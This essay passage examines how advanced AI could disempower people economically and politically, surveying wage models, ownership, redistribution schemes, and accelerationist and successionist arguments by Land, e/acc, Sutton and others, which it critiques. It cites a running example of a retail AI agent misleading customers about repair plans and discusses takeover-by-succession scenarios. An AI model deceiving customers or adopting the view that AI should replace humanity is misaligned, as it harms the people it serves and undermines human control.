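### Firms that serve nobody, and states that need nobody

Andrew Critch has described an extreme version of this economy, which he calls a "production web". In the account that Kulveit and colleagues quote from *TASRA*, companies automate their internal work to operate faster, then prefer to trade with other fully automated companies because those deals also close faster. Eventually the companies can supply one another with everything they need. A mine might sell ore to a steelworks, which sells steel to a robot factory, which sells robots to the mine. No company then needs human workers or customers,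 so none has a commercial reason to avoid harming people, for example by polluting their water.

An economist might object that every company has owners who want money they can spend, so if the owners are people, somebody eventually benefits from what the company produces. This is a good objection, and people would lose this benefit only if owners can't take the money out or choose not to. They might choose not to because a company that reinvests everything will outgrow one that pays dividends. After a few decades, the fastest-growing companies would control most of the economy, and their owners might be funds that other automated companies manage.

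In 2024, Critch estimated a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, in addition to other risks from AI. He placed most of that probability between 2030 and 2040. The estimate is his own judgement and does not come from a model or data set.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine make a similar argument about governments and other powerful groups in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025). They compare AI to oil. Rulers who live on oil revenue don't need productive taxpayers, so some resource-rich countries neglect their people. Political scientists call this the "resource curse." Drago and Laine expect whoever controls advanced AI to have the same reason to stop investing in everyone else.

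Oil states differ in how much their citizens benefit from the oil and how much say they have in government. In Equatorial Guinea, the ruling family grew rich on oil while much of the population stayed poor. Several Gulf monarchies give their citizens generous benefits but little say in government, which looks more like relative disempowerment. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and its citizens have kept both the benefits and the vote. If the pattern holds for AI, a country's institutions when the money arrives would matter a great deal.

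People might also keep less of the benefit from AI than from oil, because an oil state still needs people to guard its palaces and put down riots. Kulveit and colleagues note that even totalitarian governments have needed human agents. If machines could do this work and reliably followed the government's orders, it would not have to share its revenue with human soldiers.

### Whether property would be enough

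Many retired people produce little that anyone sells, yet they keep their houses and live on their savings. The economist Robin Hanson uses this comparison to argue that the rule of law could protect people whose work has lost its value. He reasons that AI systems would need contracts and property rights to deal with one another, and would have a reason to leave human property alone because taking it would make every other owner less secure. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson imagines computer copies of human brains doing nearly all work, while ordinary humans who own assets retire on investments that grow with the economy. In this scenario, people without assets, insurance or charity would be in serious trouble.

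Matthew Barnett, a founder of the automation company Mechanize, argues that AI systems with property and legal rights of their own would usually do better by bargaining with people than by fighting them, because a fight destroys wealth and either side might lose. On this view, someone with land or shares to sell doesn't need to be useful as a worker to trade with them.

Both arguments give a plausible reason for an AI economy to keep property law, but a weaker reason for it to protect a particular group of owners. In the nineteenth century, American courts enforced settlers' contracts while the government took land from Native Americans. The settlers could tell the two groups apart, so the seizures did little to make their own property insecure. AI systems could presumably tell humans apart from other AI systems too. Retired people, moreover, can vote and have working relatives who would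 object if someone robbed them.

Owners can also lose their influence while keeping their property. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge about the English landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the industrial revolution began but lost power to entrepreneurs. Someone who only wants a comfortable income might accept that outcome, since aristocrats in decline still live well.

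### Wages when machines can do everything

People without property would have to rely on wages or transfers. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what would happen to wages once AI can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo, an economist who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, assumes that AI can do every task with a finite amount of *compute*, or processing power, and that the supply of compute keeps growing.

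He calls work a *bottleneck* if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with energy production. Other work, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is *supplementary*. The economy eventually automates all bottleneck work, although people may continue to do some of it alongside machines. People may also keep doing supplementary work because computers are more valuable when used for other things.

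In the simplest version, where all work is a bottleneck and all workers have the same skill, total output becomes

Y = A × (Q + c × H),

where Q is the amount of compute, H is the number of workers, c is the compute needed to replace one worker, and A is the value of what one unit of compute produces. Each worker adds A × c to output and earns that amount as a wage.

Suppose there are 100 workers, one unit of compute can do the work of one worker, and A, the output of each worker or unit of compute, is $50,000. With 100 units of compute, total output is $10m and workers receive half of it. With 9,900 units, total output is $500m and workers receive 1%. Every worker still earns $50,000, and the extra $490m goes to whoever owns the computers.

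Restrepo also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. If AI firms offered a group of workers less than that, the group could move to a zone without AI and produce what it used to produce. Firms would therefore have to match what the workers could earn there. This is encouraging, but it concerns total wages, so workers with some skills could lose while others gained more.

The argument also assumes that labour and compute are the only scarce inputs. A zone without AI would have to outbid the AI economy for land and energy. Restrepo accepts that wages could then fall. The argument still guarantees that the total of wages and returns on land and other scarce inputs won't fall, but that is of little use to a worker who owns no land.

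How quickly wages change also depends on what is delaying full automation. If the limit is a shortage of compute, wages adjust gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. If compute is plentiful and the limit is software, wages can fall suddenly when machines learn the last task that a worker's skill was useful for.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) call the benefit to workers "much less assured" in *Discussion*, their published reply to Restrepo. They point out that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation, whereas today's workers already live with some automation and could lose from the move to full automation. They also doubt that firms would keep paying workers the value of what their work adds to output. If AI made its owners rich enough to dominate politics, they could change the rules that set pay, and workers might then need transfers to live on.

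Kulveit and colleagues make a similar objection about the economy as a whole. Restrepo's workers can refuse a bad wage only if somebody lets them set up their zone and keep its land, and he covers the economic side of that bargain but not the political side. Kulveit and colleagues explain how economic and political losses could reinforce each other, but they give no equations for how fast or how far this would go. They show one simulation, based on work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, in which wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so even the economic models disagree about wages.

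### Whether people would pay for the human touch

Some work might keep its value because buyers want a person to do it, as with live music or sport. The research organisation Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026) explains how this could keep labour's share of income high. Suppose a consumer's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods K and human services L:

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L).

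Machine-made goods can give the consumer up to ten units of satisfaction and human services only one, but each additional machine-made good is worth less to her than the last. If the quantity of human services (L) stays at 1 and prices reflect what another unit is worth to her, human services take 9% of her spending when the quantity of machine-made goods (K) is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. Their share rises because another machine-made good becomes almost worthless to her, while another unit of human services is worth as much as before.

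The same essay concludes that this probably won't happen. Human services would have to compete with other things that remain scarce, such as beaches and historical artefacts, and with goods whose value depends on having more than a rival, such as weapons and legal services. They would also compete for people's time. Someone who prefers a self-driving taxi wouldn't take a human-driven one even if it were free, and an evening at a concert takes time away from entertainment that may be far more absorbing. In the United States, arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

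The essay argues that most workers' share of income will probably become very small, but it takes no side on whether wages will rise or fall. A small share does not have to mean low wages. Italians, for example, earn only a small part of the world's income, and they are better off for trading with everyone else.

### Who would own the machines

If most income goes to capital, people's living standards depend on how much capital they own. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) start from the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow because the rich save more and earn better returns. They think he was wrong about the past, because machines needed people to operate them, so adding more machines made workers more valuable. Wages therefore rose as capital accumulated, which counteracted the growth in inequality, but full automation would end this effect.

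The Gini coefficient measures inequality, from 0 when everyone has the same amount to 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and every kind of capital earned the same rate of return, the income figure would rise to about 0.75. The highest income figure recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

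Even 0.75 is probably too low, because the poor tend to own the wrong kind of capital. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and 42% owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in housing, and ordinary houses can't be used to build robots. Share ownership has a Gini coefficient above 0.9. Many fast-growing AI companies are private, so ordinary savers can't buy their shares directly.

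Trammell and Patel estimate that income inequality might settle at around 0.95 if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. If some people persistently saved more, the gap would keep widening. A family that spent its capital could probably never recover, since its members couldn't work their way back up. Poor countries would face a similar problem, because they have caught up with rich ones largely by putting underused labour to work.

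These conclusions depend on full automation and on the rich continuing to save. Trammell and Patel make no claim about when full automation will arrive, and they describe what would happen without new policies. They are more hopeful than Kulveit and colleagues that democracies could act. Redistribution should be easier when nobody needs a high income as an incentive to work, and voters tend to find inherited wealth less deserved than wages.

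They also reject the idea that people must be needed in production to have political power. People can have power because they are able to cause serious disruption, and society could deliberately preserve enough of that ability to guarantee everyone a say. They compare this to people going to the gym now that many jobs no longer keep them fit. But no one uses force to stop people from exercising, whereas a government with machines to watch and restrain its citizens might remove their power to disrupt. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to help governments do this.

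### Schemes to make the income last

Several proposals would give people a continuing claim on what AI earns. They differ in who could take the claim away.

*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 report by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposes that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable share of the world's output. Such a promise is best sought early, because it costs a company little while profits on that scale seem unlikely. If the profits arrived, the company would have a strong incentive to escape the promise. Its managers could look for ways around the terms, its shareholders could press for changes, and a government would have to be willing and able to enforce the promise.

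OpenAI's history is a reason to doubt such promises. In 2019, it set up a company that limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above the limit going to the controlling non-profit. In 2025, before OpenAI had made a profit and before the limit had applied to anyone, it reorganised and gave investors ordinary shares without a cap. The non-profit received a stake of about 26% and may do well out of the change, which the attorneys general of California and Delaware let go ahead.

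A public wealth fund owns assets on the public's behalf and can pay people from the returns. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested that large American companies should transfer shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a national fund, which would pay every adult citizen. Restrepo mentions the related idea of treating compute as a public resource and sharing out what it earns.

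Alaska has run a fund like this on oil money for decades and pays residents a yearly dividend from it. The state's constitution protects the fund's capital but doesn't guarantee the dividend. In 2016, with oil revenue falling, the governor vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court upheld his decision. Alaskans could still vote against him, but under a government that didn't need to win elections, they would have had only the court.

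*Basic income.* A regular payment to everyone is easy to understand, and people can start receiving it before they own anything. But a legislature can cut it in a single budget, or leave the amount unchanged while rents rise, as in the invented economy above. A basic income protects people from poverty only if it keeps pace with the prices of things that both people and AI firms want.

*Taxes on AI* would have to pay for most of the other schemes. Legislatures can repeal them, and companies can partly escape them by moving. Trammell and Patel explain why full automation would make moving easier. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If capital earns 5% a year and she puts all new investment in the other country, she will have twice as much there after around a decade. If capital earns 100% a year, it takes a year at most. Robot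 factories also don't need to be near skilled workers.

Because capital can move abroad, Trammell and Patel think a progressive tax on it would require international agreement, though a country that attracted enough capital might grow too powerful for the others to punish. Land and other natural resources can't move, but they earn only about 5% of the world's income, so taxing them wouldn't raise enough to limit inequality. Kulveit and colleagues also favour progressive taxes on AI revenue, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps, because companies will try harder to avoid such measures the more they cost.

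National schemes leave out most of the people AI might displace. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect a country's economic power to depend increasingly on how many advanced AI chips it has. A call-centre worker in Manila may lose her job to a model running in Texas, but she can't vote for the American politicians who decide where the tax revenue goes.

Giving people capital would be harder to reverse than giving them a payment. A government can end a payment by no longer sending it, but it would have to seize shares, which other shareholders may see as a threat. The drawback is that people can sell their shares. Trammell and Patel suggest that a limit on how fast people may spend their capital might be necessary, although this would give the state control over the money again.

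The appliance chain also has a choice between a payment and an asset. It could promise its clerks their old wages, at $60m a year, or put enough money in an independent trust to pay them for 30 years. If the trust's investments earned 4% a year, it would need about $1 billion at the start, more than ten times the $100m the operator gains from the agent each year. The chain would have to borrow most of it, and lenders would want to know whether the agent's profits would last 30 years. If the chain paid the clerks year by year instead, they would bear the risk that the profits end sooner.

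## The accelerationist case for letting AI displace people

Anyone who would put $1 billion in a trust for dismissed clerks must think the clerks' losses matter. Accelerationists disagree about whether such losses matter. Some expect AI to give everyone a longer and richer life, while others would accept a future with no people in it.

The British philosopher Nick Land developed the second kind of accelerationism in the 1990s. In 2013, Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a left-wing version. They wanted automation to free people from work and scarcity. *Effective accelerationism* (e/acc) emerged online in 2022, mostly among people who work in technology.

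Supporters often make five arguments without distinguishing between them. They claim that automation is inevitable, that whatever wins a competition is better, that physics gives life a direction, that humans exist to build greater minds, and that people will benefit. Only the last claim depends on how people fare.

### It will happen anyway

In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, gives four reasons to think that power will pass to AI or to people whom AI has augmented:

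1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single view of how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The last step is the weakest. The most intelligent people don't run most countries or own most of the land. A much bigger gap in intelligence might matter more, as it does between humans and chimpanzees, but people design AI systems and decide how many to make, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over humans. The first step also proves less than it seems to, since countries can act together without agreeing on how to run the world. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, for example, they phased out most of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer.

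The founders of Mechanize respond to the ozone example in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that people can give up a technology only when something else does the job about as well. Manufacturers had substitutes for the ozone-destroying chemicals, and countries that avoid nuclear power can burn gas. Nothing could replace nuclear weapons, so several countries built them despite efforts to stop their spread. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can delay the water but not stop it.

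Their main evidence is that people working separately keep inventing the same things. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the process now used to produce the world's aluminium. The society the Spanish met in Mexico in 1519 had developed apart from theirs for more than 10,000 years, yet it also had irrigation, currency and tax officials. Barnett and colleagues accept that human cloning is an exception so far, but they say it would take decades to give anyone an advantage, while AI that replaces workers would give one quickly. A vacuum cleaner still needs a person to use it in each room, but a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms with nobody there.

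In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, compares this view to the doctrine that God has already chosen who will be saved. As counterexamples, he notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but didn't use them for transport, and that governments subsidised renewable energy for years before it could compete with coal, so people can sometimes create the substitute they lack. He also thinks no evidence could count against the view, because its defenders can say that any technology people gave up can't have been decisive.

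Of Drago's objections, his complaint about evidence most weakens a claim of certainty. He is less convincing when he asks why Mechanize recruits engineers for something inevitable. Barnett and colleagues believe that faster automation would bring medical cures sooner, so they have a reason to speed it up even if it is inevitable.

Asterisk's *The Universal Tech Tree* defends a weaker claim that is easier to accept, that technologies form a tree in which later inventions depend on earlier ones, as language models depend on computers. But the tree doesn't determine how fast people develop technologies, which ones they try first or who benefits. *Jan Kulveit's Shortform* adds that humanity could get better at coordinating, which a forecast based on past failures would miss. *Human Agency at Stake* takes a middle position, accepting that automation is inevitable but denying that this is what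 limits human agency.

Even if full automation were certain, that would not make it good. David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from what is the case to what ought to be without explaining the step. Knowing that all her patients will eventually die gives a doctor no reason to hasten their deaths.

Sutton mostly avoids this mistake. He says succession could turn out well or badly, and then encourages people to be proud of it, as they might be of their children. Patel replies that the Bolshevik Revolution was a change too, and that people would rightly worry if they expected the next generation to be Nazis, even though Nazis are human. Sutton eventually says that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This concedes a lot, because it gives people grounds to object to an event he has just called inevitable. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI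 regulation based on fear* reports a conference speech in which he likewise preferred cooperation between people and machines with different goals to regulation driven by fear.

The appliance chain's managers could similarly argue that a rival would have bought the agent if they hadn't. The clerks might then have lost their jobs anyway, which weakens the complaint about the purchase. But that doesn't explain why the managers left the reward unchanged after reading the complaints. The argument also limits the credit a company can claim. If automation would happen without Mechanize, so would the cures. Mechanize could claim credit only for bringing the cures forward, and it would then be responsible for bringing the job losses forward too.

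### Whatever wins the competition

Land thinks capitalism amplifies its own growth, because profit pays for machines, which bring in more profit, which pays for better machines. He thinks this loop is turning into an intelligence that doesn't need people. Triple Ampersand (2025) quotes his description of capitalism's history as "an invasion from the future by an artificial intelligent space". In plain terms, he claims that markets have been building an artificial mind out of human work and wants, and that eventually neither will be part of the process.

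Land expects people to object too late. In a 2017 introduction to accelerationism, which Patheos' *Christianity and Christchurch* (2019) quotes, he predicts that humans will inevitably "define this ultimate terrestrial event as a problem" and call for action. In his view, natural selection produced everything people care about, including their moral feelings, by eliminating whatever failed. He thinks people who object have no higher standard for judging the results, because nobody is outside the process.

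Suppose half of all sales in an economy go through shops with honest agents and half through shops with lying ones, and customers can't tell the difference. The honest shops grow by 10% a year and the lying ones by 30%. After ten years, the lying shops have 84% of sales, and average growth has risen from 20% to about 27%. The economy has improved by the standard of competition, even though many more customers have been misled into buying repair plans that don't cover repairs.

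Now suppose that fines cut the lying shops' growth to 5%. After ten years, the honest shops have 61% of sales. The agents are the same in both cases, but the law changed which shops won. A legislature therefore can't decide whether to fine liars by waiting to see who wins, because its decision affects the outcome.

Land could answer that legal systems compete too, and that a country which restrains its firms will lose to one that doesn't. This is sometimes true, but a country whose courts punish fraud may also grow faster, because strangers can safely do business there. Even when the ruthless country wins, its victory shows only that it was stronger, not that it deserved to win.

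The claim that people can't criticise the process that made them also needs more argument. Evolution gave people the ability to count, but a sum isn't correct just because believing it helps someone have children. Moral judgements could similarly have evolved without being judgements about what spreads. Triple Ampersand's *Rational Inhumanism Vs Landian Anti-Philosophy* (2025) accuses Land of making his position immune to reasons. The accusation has some force, since someone who thinks that only winning counts has no obvious reason to offer his readers arguments.

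Land welcomes the loss of humanity, rather than accepting it as a harm that a greater good outweighs. Mind Matters' *Future?* (2026) reports on a June 2026 *Aeon* essay by the philosopher Vincent Lê, who says Land finds joy in the idea that nothing human will survive the near future and thinks people can help only by getting out of the way. This is an extreme form of *successionism*, the view that AI should replace humans as the ruling or surviving kind of mind, even if human interests suffer. By Land's standard, cheating people wouldn't count as a failure for the appliance chain's agent, though going bankrupt could.

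### A direction from physics

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) tried to give e/acc a scientific basis in its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. "Beff Jezos" is the pen name of Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who later founded a computing company. The text starts from *dissipative adaptation*, the physicist Jeremy England's proposal that matter with a steady supply of energy may rearrange itself in ways that absorb more *free energy* (energy that can do work) and produce more *entropy* (roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out into forms that can't).

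Jezos and bayeslord claim that the universe exponentially favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy. Living things do this well, and intelligent ones do it better because they find new sources of energy. In their view, companies and states are larger organisms competing for resources, so capitalism is itself a form of intelligence. They conclude that people should speed the process up and follow the "will of the universe".

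The word "exponentially" comes from a real result in physics, which Gavin Crooks proved in the 1990s. For many systems,

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(ΔS/k),

where ΔS is the total entropy that the process produces and k is a constant. If ΔS/k is 10, the process is about 22,000 times as likely as its exact reverse. If ΔS/k is 20, it is about 485 million times as likely.

The equation compares a process with its own reversal and doesn't rank one future against another. Burning a log would produce a lot of entropy, and smoke and ash almost never turn back into a log, but a log can sit on a shelf for a century without catching fire. Whether a process happens, and how fast, depends on other facts, such as whether someone lights the log.

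*The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* says the core belief of e/acc is that a simple law favours ever more complex and intelligent life over the alternatives. England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation is much weaker than that. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* is sympathetic to e/acc, but even it suggests that explaining life and consciousness will take new physics.

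Even if the physics were right, the conclusion would not follow. One reader of the *Notes* replied with a story about a doctor who declines to treat a middle-aged woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wants her to die so that the nitrogen and phosphorus in her body can feed younger living things. He may be right about the chemistry, but that gives her no reason to go without treatment.

A supporter could say that the goal was never entropy for its own sake, since wildfires produce plenty of entropy and the movement doesn't value them. The *Notes* do refer to civilisations that turn free energy into "utility". But utility has to be useful to somebody, and the equation has no term for who benefits. The argument therefore needs a theory of what is good, which thermodynamics can't supply.

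*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* expresses no particular allegiance to biological life, and some of the movement's supporters call themselves post-humanists. They aren't worried that intelligent machines might feel nothing, because they expect unconscious minds to lose out to conscious ones. Yet chess programs beat every human player, and hardly anyone thinks the programs are conscious. If the supporters are wrong about which minds will win, the movement could succeed and produce a future with enormous factories and no welfare of any kind.

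Some technology enthusiasts reject the e/acc label for similar reasons. One of them, quoted in *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, likes accelerating progress but thinks the material a mind runs on might matter, and he doesn't regard using more energy as the greatest good.

Jezos and bayeslord also make an argument about regulation that doesn't depend on entropy. They cite R. A. Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They infer that governments should let many firms try many things, because officials can't predict a complicated economy. The point about officials is reasonable, and economists made it long before e/acc. But "fitness" here means success at spreading, so in the economy of honest and lying shops, the theorem describes lying shops displacing honest ones. Variety among firms helps customers only when the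 methods that spread also serve them.

### Humans as a bootloader

In 2014, Elon Musk said he hoped humans were not just "the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A bootloader is a small program that loads a computer's main software at startup and is then no longer needed. In Arena's *The Silicon Man* (2026), Ginevra Davis argues that serving as this bootloader could be the purpose of human life, and one worth being proud of.

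Davis starts from the idea that a thing can have a purpose even if nobody designed it. A finch's beak is for cracking nuts because the need to crack nuts explains why the beak exists. Humans could have a purpose in the same way. Carbon chemistry can start life without a designer but can't produce a computer chip, so evolution had to produce a creature that could make one. Davis thinks that creating superintelligence will be the most consequential thing humans ever do, and that this makes it their purpose in this sense.

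Davis recognizes that having a purpose isn't enough to give life meaning. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people discovering that aliens had bred them for food. They would know their purpose, but few would regard it as the meaning of their lives. Davis adds that a purpose should be grand, connect with ordinary lives and be good. Superintelligence would be grand, and it would connect with ordinary lives because developers train today's models on what people have written, from novels to Reddit posts. Davis calls its goodness the "most tenuous" of her conditions.

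The comparison with the beak also has a more basic flaw. Finches have strong beaks because earlier finches with strong beaks cracked more nuts and left more offspring. No earlier humans survived because they had built a superintelligence. Building one may be a consequence of the brains people have, but it doesn't explain why they have them. Even an enormous consequence needn't be a purpose, as when the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs made room for large mammals.

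Davis supports her claim about goodness with a dilemma. If nothing really matters, people lose nothing of value when AI displaces them. If something does matter, it must be a real feature of the universe, which an AI should be able to discover as well as a human can, and perhaps better.

The first half of the dilemma won't comfort anyone who cares about her children, and the dilemma leaves out the common view that pain may matter because of what it is like for whoever feels it. A superintelligence could then know every fact about a person's pain and still not care, just as a fraudster can understand that his victim will lose her home. Davis says that AI could destroy human civilisation out of indifference, as builders destroy ant colonies. Her hope depends on the AI's insight leading it to good aims.

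### Whether a smarter mind would have better values

In 2012, the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the standard reason for doubting this. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any *final goal*, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means roughly skill in prediction, planning and finding ways to achieve ends. A system could use all of that skill to make paperclips, and learning more chemistry would make it better at producing them without changing its goal.

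Bostrom's orthogonality thesis resembles Hume's view that reason doesn't move anyone to act without some desire. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics* points out that Bostrom's claim is narrower, because it concerns final goals rather than morality. The thesis is also only about which minds are possible, so it allows for both kind and callous superintelligences but doesn't predict which a company is likely to build. Bostrom also allows exceptions, such as a mind that strongly wants to be stupid and so might not stay intelligent for long.

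Land rejects the orthogonality thesis. AI researchers have noted that agents with very different final goals would share some intermediate aims, such as surviving, acquiring resources and becoming smarter. Land thinks these are the only aims that last, and that any other final value is an intermediate aim that has grown out of proportion. *Of Machines and Monkeys* explains that people who believe in orthogonality object when a means such as making money becomes an end in itself, while Land denies that there was ever a higher end for it to displace.

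Land's best-known argument adapts a thought experiment about Gandhi. In the original, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill, because he opposes killing now. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi far more intelligent but might also change his values in ways he can't foresee. Land argues that if Gandhi refuses this pill, he is choosing to stay stupid to protect his present opinions, and Land expects minds that make this choice to lose to minds that don't.

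Jessica Taylor, who used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes in her *Book Review* of Land's *Xenosystems* that this argument defeats only the less technical versions of orthogonality, which assume that intelligence should serve the values humans already have. That seems right. A paperclip maker has an excellent reason to become smarter, since it could then make more paperclips, and a reason to check that each upgrade leaves its goal unchanged. If checking is difficult, competition may favour minds that skip this step. That would affect which minds spread, but a paperclip maker would still be possible.

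Even if Land were right, his conclusion would not help people. A mind that cared only about becoming smarter would give no weight to anyone's welfare, which is the kind of indifference in question here.

Some moral realists, who believe that moral facts exist independently of anyone's opinion, doubt the thesis for a more hopeful reason. They think a superintelligence would discover the moral facts, as it would mathematical ones, and then act on them. Whether it would act on them is disputed. Many philosophers think that a fully rational agent who recognised that cruelty was wrong would have at least some motive to avoid it. Bostrom can accept this and reply that the system might not be fully rational in their sense. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit called him irrational, but such a man could still be a brilliant engineer.

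In Andon Labs' vending simulation, more capable models didn't consistently behave better, which is modest evidence that how developers train a model matters a great deal to its conduct. But present models are far from superintelligent, so a realist could say that they haven't yet learned enough.

Even a superintelligence that acted on the true morality might not look after people. If that morality required giving resources to whoever could enjoy them most, and machines could enjoy them more than people, the superintelligence would give the resources to machines. Some people would welcome that and consider objections to it prejudiced.

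### The lives of people now alive

Other accelerationists promise that people will be better off. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrows Land's picture of technology and capital driving each other upwards, but he sees the process as good for people. This machine, he writes, "may be the most pro-human thing there is". He believes that AI can save lives in medicine, on the roads and elsewhere, and that slowing it down will therefore cause deaths. He calls it a form of murder when people die because AI that could have saved them was held back.

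Barnett and colleagues give similar reasons for wanting full automation sooner. They expect it to bring cures that greatly lengthen the lives of billions of people already born, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. Tech Newsday's *San Francisco Firm Says It Out Loud* reports that Barnett, when asked whether automating all work was ethical, replied that if society became much wealthier, the gain would outweigh the downsides of job losses.

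The argument that delaying AI would lead to preventable deaths deserves to be taken seriously, and its strength depends on how many deaths AI would prevent and how much the delay would reduce the risk of AI killing everyone. About 60 million of the world's roughly 8 billion people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths, a one-year delay for safety work would save more of the people now alive if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than about 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, a reduction of more than 0.075 points would be enough.

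The same concern for living people can therefore favour going faster or slower, depending on how dangerous AI is and how much a delay would help. Andreessen doesn't weigh the two because he dismisses the danger, arguing that AI is a tool that people build, own and control. But people could own every machine and still come to harm, as the appliance chain's customers do.

The cures also don't justify every use of AI. A laboratory could use AI to look for cancer drugs while the appliance chain kept its clerks. An accelerationist might reply that ordinary commercial uses pay for the research. This is partly true, since firms that sell models to retailers can spend the revenue on better models. That is a reason to permit sales agents in general, but it is a reason to permit false claims about repair plans only if the lies bring in money that honest selling couldn't and enough of that money reaches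 the laboratories.

Andreessen also makes an economic argument, citing William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep only about 2% of the value their technologies create and the rest goes to others. Nordhaus studied the United States in the second half of the twentieth century, when most people could share in growth through their wages. Full automation would remove that route. The 2% figure is also an average, so it may not hold for a particular product. The appliance chain, for example, gained more than three times the new value that its agent created.

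Barnett's reply about wealth has the same weakness as the Kaldor-Hicks test, since the losers may never receive compensation. According to Tech Newsday, Mechanize had offered no detailed plan for the job losses, though it suggested a universal basic income might support people. Without one, a clerk who lost her job wouldn't share in the wealth Barnett describes.

Andreessen and Barnett have to answer these objections because they defend automation by its effects on people. A profitable system that left people worse off would be a failure by their own standard. Land can't call it a failure on those grounds, and neither can anyone who measures success by energy use or regards humanity as a bootloader for AI. Someone who says only that automation is inevitable has no standard of success. *Handoverism*, the view that putting aligned AI in control may serve human interests best, also judges AI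 by its effects on people, even though it would give machines more power than Andreessen says he expects.

### The movement by 2026

Land's influence has grown, though often among people who reject his conclusion. Lê, quoted in Mind Matters, says Land's ideas now reach mainstream politics and technology in "distorted and partial forms". Tucker Carlson and Silicon Valley entrepreneurs are among those interested in them. White supremacists have also adopted the name "accelerationism" for their hope of causing social collapse. Lê stresses that they want to restore an old human order, while Land has no interest in preserving any human population.

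The e/acc movement now includes companies as well as online posts. Verdon's firm, Extropic, raised $14.1 million to build AI hardware that uses the physics he writes about. Mechanize builds environments in which developers train and test AI models, according to an announcement in *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, and its backers include Patrick Collison, a co-founder of Stripe, and Jeff Dean of Google. Its founders, who had worked at Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies trends in AI, lost some goodwill when they launched it. Fortune quotes a campaigner for pausing AI who called Besiroglu, one of the founders, a traitor.

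Mechanize promises the public "radical abundance" rather than extinction. Its founders believe automation is inevitable, but they also argue that people should welcome it because it will make their lives longer and less painful. A clerk who loses her job can check that promise against her own life, which she couldn't do with a claim about the will of the universe.

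## Whether it is a prejudice to put human interests first

Anyone who counts the clerks' losses against the appliance chain assumes that human welfare matters more than what machines achieve. Some people in the AI industry call that assumption a prejudice. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, is the best known of them because of an argument with Elon Musk at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that Page predicted many kinds of intelligence would compete for resources and the best would win. Musk said the machines would destroy humanity, and Page then called him a "specieist", meaning someone who favours humans over the digital life of the future.

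Metz and colleagues interviewed two of the guests, but Musk has done much of the retelling. In April 2026, while suing OpenAI, he testified that Page had said it would be fine if AI wiped out all humans, as long as AI survived, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. A jury rejected the lawsuit in May. *Life 3.0*, a 2017 book by the physicist Max Tegmark, gives some support to Musk's account. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, summarising an essay in the *Wall Street Journal*, says the book describes Page arguing that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution.

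Whatever Page said at the party, the accusation deserves an answer, because philosophers had developed a serious argument for it decades earlier.

### From animals to machines

The psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, and the philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. It means giving a being's interests less weight merely because of its species. In *All Animals Are Equal*, Singer (1974) asks what makes racial and sexual discrimination wrong. People differ in strength, talent and intelligence, so equality can't depend on their being alike. He thinks it depends on a principle of equal consideration, under which similar interests count equally, whoever has them. A racist breaks this principle by discounting someone's pain because of her skin colour. Singer argues that people break it in the same way when they discount an animal's pain because the animal isn't human.

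Equal consideration doesn't mean identical treatment. A pig has no interest in voting, so denying it a vote doesn't wrong it, but it does have an interest in avoiding pain.

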